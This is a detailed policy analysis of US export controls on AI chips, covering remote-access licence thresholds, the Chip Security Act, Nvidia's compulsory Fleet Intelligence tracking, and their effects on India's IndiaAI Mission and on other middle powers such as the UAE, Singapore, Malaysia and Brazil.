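It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold. They would fit in 95 eight-chip servers and cost about $23 million at $30,000 per chip. It would take only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

This threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a little over 2% of the 10^26 at which the 2023 executive order required reporting. Most data centres the rule covers could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. BIS may have set the threshold low because a Chinese company can rent from several unconnected operators at once, though a lower threshold also covers more ordinary commercial work.

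Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between linked sites. If a company rents 400 H100s in Mumbai and 400 in Chennai to a Chinese customer, and the two data centres work as one system, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

The licence requirement also applies to chips the operator already has. Suppose the Mumbai company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s for Indian customers and a year later agrees to rent 800 of them to a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. The chips stay in the same racks, but their use has changed, so the company needs an American licence. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not remove this requirement, because a controlled chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server.

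Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. Washington cannot stop chips that are already installed, so it warns that data centres that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

Timed replies cannot detect this kind of use, because a rented chip stays where it should be. BIS instead expects data centres to investigate their customers. The rule requires "robust due diligence", which covers direct and indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An Indian operator would have to ask its customers about any Chinese parent companies on Washington's behalf, even where Indian law does not restrict the service.

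### Five countries and an exception for American companies

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Johnson, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick determined that chips sent there faced a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. This requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so it can apply to a hospital's small cluster as well as a cloud company's large one.

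Buyers headquartered in the US, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from the licence requirement if they qualify and the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft could in principle use this exemption to bring chips to a data centre it owns near São Paulo, while a Brazilian competitor there would have to apply for a licence. The distinction is defensible as a way to stop diversion, because American officials can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish it. But it works against AI sovereignty, because Brazil's quickest way to get more computing on its territory is to let an American company own it.

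| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| China and other countries in the groups of security, missile or embargo concern | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Yes, with an exemption for qualifying American companies |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies from embargoed countries or Macau more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes |
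| India, for ordinary use by Indian customers | Generally no |

### India's position

Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026) names the five countries, and India is not among them. India is also outside the groups for which BIS restored the older licence requirements: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). BIS took India out of D:4 in 2011, and in 2018 added it to A:5, a group made up mostly of close American allies. An Indian company can therefore generally buy Nvidia's chips for use in India without an American licence. This is a better position than the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule offered, and better than Brazil's or Singapore's today.

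India could lose that position quickly. Companies in Brazil and Singapore could also generally buy the same chips without a licence until 19 November, when BIS imposed the new requirement because of the risk of diversion. India has already had one diversion case, the reported shipments to Russia through a pharmaceutical company. A few more could give Washington grounds to add India to the list within days.

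A country's status can also improve for reasons that have little to do with chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove the United Arab Emirates from two of its groups of concern, including D:4. It cited the country's role as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including a recent operation. India has been a major defence partner since 2016, which may help to protect its position. By the same logic, a quarrel with the United States could lower a country's status. Fortune (2025) suggested before President Trump took office that he might use chip licences to bargain in trade talks with "second-tier" countries.

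No treaty guarantees India's access to AI chips. The Indian government can protest if BIS changes the rules, and Indian companies can submit comments, but BIS can put the change into effect before reading them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon add a tracking requirement that would apply to India regardless of its licence status. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the commerce secretary would have to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a supplier sends to, or transfers within, a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at enactment.

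The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it need not be in the chip. Rehman counts about four options, including timed location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. One is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. The host has no formal role in the choice, although some options would reveal much more than others.

The original bill of May 2025 was stricter. It specifically required location verification and gave the department 180 days. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that lobbying by the chip industry produced the longer deadline, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise. The second objection is sound, because dummy servers like those American prosecutors described in the Super Micro case are much easier to set up when everyone knows the inspection date. The department could fix this by ordering random visits,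 which the quoted definition does not prevent.

The bill is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were moving to include it in the defence bill with two other China measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chip-making equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. The MATCH Act would affect the Netherlands and Japan most, because their companies make much of that equipment.

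Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal says the tracking measure requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so a buyer might still be able to comply without sending timed replies. The negotiators had not released the bill's text by 4 December. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

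It is therefore unclear whether the Chip Security Act's clause excluding kill switches has survived. For India, this clause matters more than the deadline. The committee's version requires verifying whether someone has diverted a chip, and a chip can meet that requirement without shutting down. But the definition of a security mechanism is broad, so without an explicit exclusion, a later commerce secretary could argue that it covers a location check that triggers an automatic shutdown.

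### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

Some Indian companies will have to report their chips' locations even if Congress never passes the bill. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new remote access rules worldwide.

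Bloomberg described Nvidia's export compliance push as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia announced the push just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China. The company had already tried something similar on a smaller scale in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

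Nvidia's requirement applies more widely in India than the November rule does. Yotta, an Indian company that rents out Nvidia chips, generally needs no American licence to buy them for Indian customers, but as a neocloud outside the United States it would have to run Nvidia's software. An Indian ministry that owns its chips appears to be exempt because it is not a neocloud, but if it rents chips from a neocloud, those chips will send their data to Nvidia. American neoclouds are exempt, so the requirement, like the licence exemption in Brazil, treats companies differently by nationality.

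Nvidia has set no start date for the requirement, and in its announcement it did not define a neocloud or say what happens to one that refuses. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying it. Most customers could not replace Nvidia soon, so the company can impose the requirement without a statute. An Indian neocloud could negotiate the terms or complain to India's competition authority, but it has no American regulation to challenge because Nvidia set the requirement itself.

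India could respond with its own law, for example one that forbids data centres to send operating data abroad. Its neoclouds would then have to break either Indian law or Nvidia's terms, unless Nvidia agreed to receive less data or to keep it in India. The threat of such a law might be more useful to India than the law itself, since Nvidia wants to keep selling there.

### The arguments in Washington

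Supporters of the three bills think sellers of sensitive technology should at least track what they sell. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag showing its destination country. Huang conceded at the Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Since the smuggling is no longer in dispute, opponents have to show that tracking would not help enough to justify its cost and risks.

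The industry's case against the controls has become harder to make since Nvidia adopted a form of tracking itself. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to pass the defence bill without the chip controls, to avoid harming the American chip industry. That concern applies more to a sales ban than to a location check. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China anyway, and the published estimates for running landmark servers come to a few million dollars a year. A more serious commercial risk is that buyers in friendly countries will distrust American chips and pay for alternatives. They have few today, but a government planning data centres for the 2030s may reasonably prefer a supplier that imposes fewer conditions.

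Nvidia now also wants Congress to authorise the remote access rules explicitly, which suggests that the company thinks BIS's current legal authority could be challenged. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre deals contestable. If a court agreed with the critics, it could strike down part of the November rule. Nvidia, which has already applied the rule worldwide, would then have to decide whether to keep applying that part.

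For a host state, a statute could be better than leaving these decisions to Nvidia and BIS. India, for example, has no vote in Congress, but it could read the law, lobby over its wording and hold Washington to any limit on kill switches, whereas Nvidia can change its conditions of supply at any time. But a statute would cover every chipmaker under American jurisdiction, so India could no longer avoid the requirement by buying from AMD. Congress is also slow to amend its laws, and a badly drafted tracking requirement might stay in force after the government that wanted it has left office.

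## India's computing programme and where it depends on others

India can buy most American AI chips without a licence today, and the IndiaAI Mission, its public computing programme, relies on that access. The government owns few of the programme's chips. Private companies buy or rent the rest, and the government pays part of the bill when an Indian researcher, startup or ministry uses them. A publicly funded computing job can therefore depend on an agreement between an Indian company and Nvidia that the government did not sign.

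### What the mission provides

Indian ministers regularly report the IndiaAI Mission's figures to parliament. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) gives the March 2026 chip count, and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives the August project count. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, but the mission's total also includes other types.

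| Item | Latest official figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Rs 103.7 billion over five years (about $1.2 billion) | March 2024 |
| Chips on offer | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Average price to the user | About Rs 65 an hour (about 75 US cents) | March 2026 |
| Price of an H100 | Rs 92 an hour | July 2025 |
| Companies providing chips | 15 | August 2026 |
| Approved projects | 237, with 9.3 million GPU-hours | August 2026 |

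American firms supplied all of these chips, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up 77% of the first 18,693. The rest of the pool includes chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

Companies compete to join the programme by bidding an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder joins first, and others can join if they match the lowest bid, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division. After three rounds the average winning bid was nearly Rs 115 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government pays 40% of the cost for most users, which would leave them paying about Rs 69 an hour, close to the official average of Rs 65.

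The total counts chips that companies have agreed to offer, including many that already existed. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that bidders had already installed 14,461 of the first 18,693. The mission has therefore both made existing chips cheaper to use and encouraged companies to buy more.

Approved use looks low for a pool of this size. The 9.3 million approved hours come to 244 hours for each of the 38,231 chips, or about ten days of continuous work. The total probably leaves out the companies building large models. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports that one of them, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s from the Indian cloud company Yotta with a subsidy of Rs 987 million. At Rs 92 an hour, that subsidy would buy 10.7 million hours. Still, a senior official told Business Standard in October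 that Indian demand was too weak to keep the providers' chips busy.

Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026), meanwhile, reports that Indian founders say they struggle to get chips. Both accounts could be true, because a growing company may want thousands of the newest chips for years, while the mission lends mostly older ones to approved projects.

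The government plans to address weak demand by encouraging providers to rent spare chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The American rule on rented chips made this plan riskier five weeks after officials described it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that sellers are warning neoclouds against renting to Chinese customers. An Indian provider that broke the rule while trying to rent out idle chips could lose its supply of new ones, which would also hurt its subsidised Indian users.

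The government has also promised to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 chips. Paying Rs 115 per chip for every hour would cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half the mission's budget. The United States announced the AI Diffusion Rule and abandoned it within four months, so American policy could change several times during such a contract. The contract should specify who bears the loss if a foreign order stops the chips.

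### From the order to the researcher's job

Suppose a university team in Guwahati wants to train a speech-recognition model for Assamese, and the mission assigns it a chip that Yotta has bought from Nvidia. The team deals only with Indian organisations, but outsiders have some power over its work from the time Yotta orders the chip.

Yotta generally needs no American licence to import the chips it orders from Nvidia. But it does need Nvidia to supply them, and Nvidia said in August that demand was much higher than it could meet. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company supports "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. India has no alliance treaty with the United States, and Nvidia has not said where Indian buyers would rank. If Yotta's order were delayed by six months, it might be hard to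 tell whether the cause was a political decision or an ordinary shortage.

Once the chips are installed, Nvidia's control of the firmware would let it delay the team's work by withholding a fix, or stop the work with a restrictive update if Yotta installed it. The team's program will probably also use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which makes it harder to switch to another maker. The team probably won't need attestation for Assamese recordings, but a hospital training on patient records might. By default, Nvidia would check the attestation report.

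Yotta, which operates the data centre, is subject to Indian law. But it will have to run Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia would see where the chip was and how hard it was working, though not the recordings or the model. Nvidia will itself be an operator in one of Yotta's newer clusters, which has more than 20,000 chips. Business Standard reports that Nvidia will run its own cloud service there under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion.

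If the mission assigned the team an Amazon chip instead, the operator might be American. The official price list from NeGD (2025) includes Amazon's Trainium chips, offered by an Indian company, Vensysco, under names such as "trn1.32xlarge". Customers rent a machine of that name in Amazon's cloud, so Vensysco appears to be reselling a service that Amazon runs. Amazon could suspend that service, as Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's, even if the servers were in Mumbai.

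Chips may eventually fail, and each replacement would be another export. If about 0.45% of chips fail each year, the mission's pool would lose about 170 annually. Refusing replacements would be a weak sanction because India would lose only about 2% of its chips in five years, though heavily used chips may fail more often. Withholding newer generations of chips would do much more harm.

| Step | Who outside India has power | What they can see | What they can delay or stop |
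|---|---|---|---|
| Export | US government | The buyer and intended use, if the sale needs a licence | New deliveries |
| Allocation | The chip maker | The size and timing of the order | New deliveries |
| Firmware and drivers | The chip maker | Little, unless the software sends reports | Fixes; in principle the chip itself, through an update |
| Attestation | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | The chip's identity and network address | Jobs that require a pass |
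| Cloud operation | Nvidia, through Fleet Intelligence | Location and level of use | Future supply, if the operator refuses to report |
| Cloud operation on Amazon's or Google's service | Amazon or Google | The customer's account and use | The service |
| Repair and replacement | The chip maker and the US government | Which chips have failed | Replacements |

### An Indian chip

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, said on 4 November 2026 that India wanted its own GPU in about 24 months, which would be late 2028. The project belongs to the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, which subsidises chip design and manufacturing. Making tens of thousands of the chips, with software good enough to attract users from Nvidia, would take longer.

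India already has processor designs, and Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports plans to commercialise two families of them, SHAKTI and VEGA. Both use RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that any company can use without buying a licence. These general-purpose processors would not replace an H100, but engineers who have worked on them would be useful to the GPU project.

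Making an advanced chip in India is much further off. Tata Electronics is building a factory at Dholera, in Gujarat, with the Taiwanese company PSMC, to make chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre chip, released in 2015, had about 8 billion transistors, a tenth as many as the H100. The government's targets are 7 nanometres by 2030 and 3 nanometres by 2032. If it meets them, India will reach 3 nanometres ten years after TSMC began volume production at that generation in 2022.

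By August 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs 1.64 trillion, and three were in commercial production, according to ANI. The early plants, such as the one in Gujarat owned by the American company Micron, package and test chips instead of fabricating them. That work creates jobs and skills, but it doesn't give India control over an AI chip's circuitry or keys.

A GPU designed in India and made by TSMC could arrive years before one made in India. It would give India most of the benefit that a chip made there would offer on hardware controls, because Indian engineers would hold the keys and write the firmware. American export law would still cover the chip, however.

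Domestic factories would also leave India dependent on imported materials. IANS's *India must build critical materials ecosystem for chip industry* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, called this one of the biggest vulnerabilities in India's quest for technological sovereignty. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia episode prods India to speed up its semiconductor mission* (2026) points out that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials. An Indian chip industry could therefore make the country less dependent on the United States but more dependent on China.

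### Models, data rules and an Emirati supercomputer

India has made faster progress with models. The mission has selected 20 proposals for domestic models, and their developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. If the US government again cut off foreign users of an American model, Indian hospitals and ministries could use one of these instead, though it might not perform as well.

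The Indian AI startup Sarvam trains on Nvidia hardware and, since August, has had Nvidia as an investor. Nvidia's shareholding is too small to let it direct the company, but it gives Sarvam another reason to stay with Nvidia's chips. The Indian government is also due to take a stake of 1–2% in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

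Indian law also controls where some data may go. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally lets personal data leave the country, but the government can block transfers to countries it names. Neither rule clearly covers the operating data that Fleet Intelligence collects. Singh and Sengupta also distinguish storing data in a country from controlling it, because a foreign company may still be able to access and manage data on an Indian server.

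The state will have more direct control over a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second) that it has ordered for a government data centre in Delhi. Its nominal performance equals that of about 1,100 H100s, or 3% of the mission's chip count. Because the government will own the system, Nvidia's tracking requirement for neoclouds should not apply to it.

A much larger machine is due to come through the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chip company, and an Abu Dhabi university. The two governments formalised the agreement in May. The Emirates will provide the money and Cerebras the chips, while Indian rules will govern the machine and require its data to stay in India. Eight exaflops is roughly the rated speed of 8,100 H100s, although chipmakers count operations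 differently.

Joshi presents the deal as managed interdependence, in which India gets computing on its own territory under its own rules. The deal reduces India's reliance on Nvidia, because Cerebras has its own chips and software. But Cerebras, like Nvidia, is under American jurisdiction, and Indian data rules do not govern which firmware it signs. The deal also makes India rely on an Emirati company, G42. Joshi cites reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate such facilities for governments, with India as its first customer. If G42 operates this one, India will need the right to take over in a dispute and staff who can run the machine.

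### What New Delhi has said

The Indian government appears to have taken no public position on location checks, operating licences or remote disablement in AI chips. By early December 2026 it had not publicly responded to Nvidia's tracking requirement, and no official reaction to the November rule on rented chips was known. Its statements have been about access to technology more generally.

The closest official statement on a kill switch concerns AI models. In June 2026, after the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, Krishnan raised India's concerns at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. India had joined the group in February. Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that American officials had assured him that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026,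 *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

Taken literally, that assurance would rule out disabling chips India already has, and perhaps refusing to renew a chip's operating licence. It would still let Washington refuse to sell India the next generation of chips. But American officials gave the assurance on the sidelines of a summit, in a discussion about models, and no written version is public. India could ask for a written agreement that repeats the assurance and names chips.

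In a February 2026 joint statement on a planned interim trade deal, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. They did not say in the statement what monitoring or restrictions might apply to those GPUs.

By September, Krishnan was less reassured. In a speech reported in Business Standard's *India must build chip capacity to guard against tech denial* (2026), he said that other countries had recently denied India technology, and that friendly countries could too. He wanted India to become so important to electronics supply chains that it could retaliate, protecting itself through "mutually assured disruption".

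India is a long way from that position in AI chips. Nvidia could stop supplying most of India's AI industry. A quarrel would also hurt Nvidia somewhat, because it employed more than 4,000 people in India in 2024 and India could disrupt their engineering work. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that year that India provided only a small part of the company's revenue, and other customers are waiting for its chips.

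The abandoned Diffusion Rule shows how much India could lose from a change in American policy. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 of its GB300s. Unless Washington had approved Yotta separately, the rule would have limited the whole country to less than a quarter of that order through 2027, even if each chip counted for no more than an older B200.

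### Whether to accept the conditions

Indian commentators disagree about how much to rely on foreign technology, and most discuss models or chip purchases without mentioning hardware controls. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts the views of Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam. Nilekani wants India to lead the world in uses of AI, a goal it can pursue with other countries' models. Raghavan warns of "technological colonisation".

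Nilekani's view supports accepting conditions to get chips now. Total Nvidia computing power is doubling about every 10 months, so if India bought nothing for 24 months while waiting for its own GPU, its share would fall to less than a fifth of its present level. Indian engineers would also have fewer chips for learning to build models during that time. Having to report its chip's location would barely burden the Assamese speech project, which would end without the chip.

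To refuse conditions, India would also need another supplier, and it has no good one. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon are all American, so buying from several of them would make India less dependent on Nvidia but not on Washington. Chinese chips would bring a similar risk from a government with which India has a border dispute. The mission's list of chip makers supports Ahluwalia's (2026) conclusion in *Why India's Sovereign AI Requires Global Collaborations*.

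The case for refusing starts with the way a buyer's dependence on Nvidia grows after the purchase. Each new cluster brings more programs written for CUDA, more technicians trained on Nvidia's systems and longer contracts, so leaving becomes more expensive. Nvidia can also add conditions later, through an update or the terms of the next sale. It is now making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for Indian neoclouds, which bought many of their chips before Fleet Intelligence existed.

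Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, argues that India should be a country that "cannot be switched off", but need not win the race to build the best model. By that standard, India could tolerate chips that report their location, but not chips that depend on a licence that expires. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, urges India to ask what the world needs instead of which applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure. This approach is close to Krishnan's idea of becoming indispensable, but it would take many years.

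An Indian GPU also needs customers. If every provider has signed a long contract for Nvidia's chips by 2028, the Indian one may fail commercially even if it works. The government could prevent this by reserving some of the mission's future purchases for the Indian chip. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues against spending so heavily on computing, citing an estimate that it takes over 40% of the mission's budget. Sahdev would rather fund data in Indian languages, because chips keep getting cheaper. Falling prices don't help a buyer whom the seller has cut off, but the argument does count against stockpiling, since a chip bought today will be outdated within a few years.

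Refusing American conditions on every chip would hurt India more than Nvidia as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Refusal is more realistic for defence and other essential systems, which need far fewer chips than the whole country does and which the government can own. *Chips, Code, and Control* (Abhivardhan and Panda, 2026) proposes a similar division for data, with defence, health and government records staying in the country while ordinary commercial data moves more freely.

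For rented chips, the government's strongest tool is its purchasing. It could require companies seeking a share of the next five-year contract to keep detailed operating data in India, tell the ministry about new conditions from suppliers, and refuse updates that add a remote shutdown. Nvidia might reject some of these terms, but it would have to say so before the government committed its money.

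## How other middle powers have chosen

India has not said which chip controls it would accept. Other governments have had to choose, either when they asked Washington for large supplies of chips or when Washington imposed new licence requirements on them. None of their agreements is known to require a location check or an off-switch in the chip. Buyers have instead promised to exclude Chinese equipment, allow inspections, or leave most of the chips under American control.

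### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates first tried to build its AI industry with both American and Chinese help. As Joshi recounts, this approach ended in 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to the country because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. G42, the Emirati group that is to build India's 8-exaflop supercomputer, then agreed to remove its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments backed.

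A much larger deal followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with America's, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a draft under which the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, so most of the computing power would be in the Emirates but owned by American companies.

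Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. Microsoft reported that by November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the Emirates, or about 6,800 H100s by TPP, and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. Later that month the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. If a GB300's TPP is no higher than a B200's, each company's allowance is about 1.26 billion TPP. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary sales to all of the Emirates at 790 million TPP.

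Humain had announced in May 2025 that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The November approval covered that first order and nearly as many more. It would let Saudi Arabia own the chips through Humain, provided the company met what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 accepted the same condition. The department did not publish the details, so the requirements could include location checks. Even if they don't, Nvidia's new tracking requirement for neoclouds seems to apply to both companies when they rent chips to others.

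Chatham House calls the Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because they used their money, energy and location to win concessions. Joshi agrees that the Emirates gained leverage, but adds that they replaced dependence on Beijing with deeper dependence on Washington. Few countries could repeat the bargain, since the Emirates have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, more than 100 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

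### Five countries under new licences

In November 2026, the United States imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which they had not negotiated. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, more licence rules or blacklisting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

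Singapore responded by offering American officials access. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could help them check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). It had already done so in June 2025, when BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The government says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them.

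That cooperation did not keep Singapore off the November list. Its government is now in talks with Washington about "trusted access" for legitimate users. Location checks might help its case, because a chip's timed reply would show where it went, while an invoice shows where the buyer is registered. In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only 1% of the chips, because most went straight to other countries.

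Malaysia had already tightened its own law in July 2025, when it began to require a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. But that rule applies when chips leave, and officials do not know who holds the chips that have arrived. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had told the United States to "give us a list" of importers. Washington may not have a complete list either, because most of these sales needed no American licence before 19 November. Nvidia and its distributors would have better records.

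Johari's request matters for hardware controls because Malaysia was asking for information about chips on its own territory. Fleet Intelligence sends location reports to Nvidia and the data centre. If Malaysia's trade ministry received them too, they would help it enforce its own permit rule.

Malaysia has a lot to lose. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*), and some of those projects depend on Chinese customers. The government told data centres to obey the new rule and ordered 117 approved projects not to deal with Megaspeed or six related companies on the US blacklist. One of the six reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). A location check would not have exposed this arrangement.

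Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept limits on Chinese companies that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. But the November rule covers chips imported into Malaysia, so accepting the American condition would not remove the licence requirement. Indonesia and Thailand face the same requirement, and neither is known to have struck a deal over it.

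Brazil was the least expected country on the list. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion is the large data centre TikTok plans at the port of Pecém, which would mean the United States restricted every Brazilian buyer because of one foreign customer.

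The Brazilian government is also trying to buy an AI supercomputer for about R$1 billion. Officials told Folha that the purchase would now need Washington's approval, because the main suppliers that fit the tender are Nvidia and AMD (Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026)). American licence reviews took 62 days on average in 2025, according to Folha's *Restrição dos EUA a exportação de chips de IA entra em vigor* (2026). The possibility of a refusal would matter more than the wait. The agency running the tender had suspended it on 29 October to revise the specifications (Queiroz (2026), *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*), so the rule did not cause the project's present delay.

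### Buyers with something to sell

South Korea has the strongest position of any middle power in AI hardware, because its companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for government projects. The South Korean government made no public promise about monitoring in return.

But the United States can also put pressure on Korean chipmakers. In August 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories, and it later replaced that permission with one-year approvals. This gave Washington the same power over the factories that an expiring licence would give it over a chip.

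The European Union went further in a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, which said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. The United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. The statement does not mention hardware controls, but its wording would allow the United States to propose location checks. Europe could use the same negotiations to refuse remote disablement, and the size of its planned purchase (about 1.3 million chips at $30,000 each) gives it reason to expect the United States to listen.

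Europe would put many of those chips in "gigafactories", publicly supported data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In June 2025, Mistral, France's leading AI company, announced a private project to install 18,000 GB300s near Paris. Both plans increase European ownership but leave Nvidia's keys and firmware in place.

To gain more independence further down the supply chain, Japan's government subsidises Rapidus, a company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027 with technology from IBM. Chatham House notes that Japan meanwhile relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing and develops Japanese-language models for government services. A Japanese factory would protect the country against a crisis in Taiwan, but American export law would probably still cover the factory's chips.

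Canada announced C$2 billion for sovereign computing in December 2024. Its first large award, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI company Cohere, which was to use a new data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American neocloud. Because Nvidia's tracking requirement appears to exempt American neoclouds, Canada would face more monitoring if it bought computing from Canadian companies instead.

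| State | What it gave or promised | What it got | Known monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Removal of Huawei equipment from G42, aligned security rules, investment in the US | Licences for G42 and American companies | Reports, on unpublished terms |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting commitments | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain | Reports, on unpublished terms |
| Singapore | Help with American inspections | Talks on "trusted access" | On-site checks |
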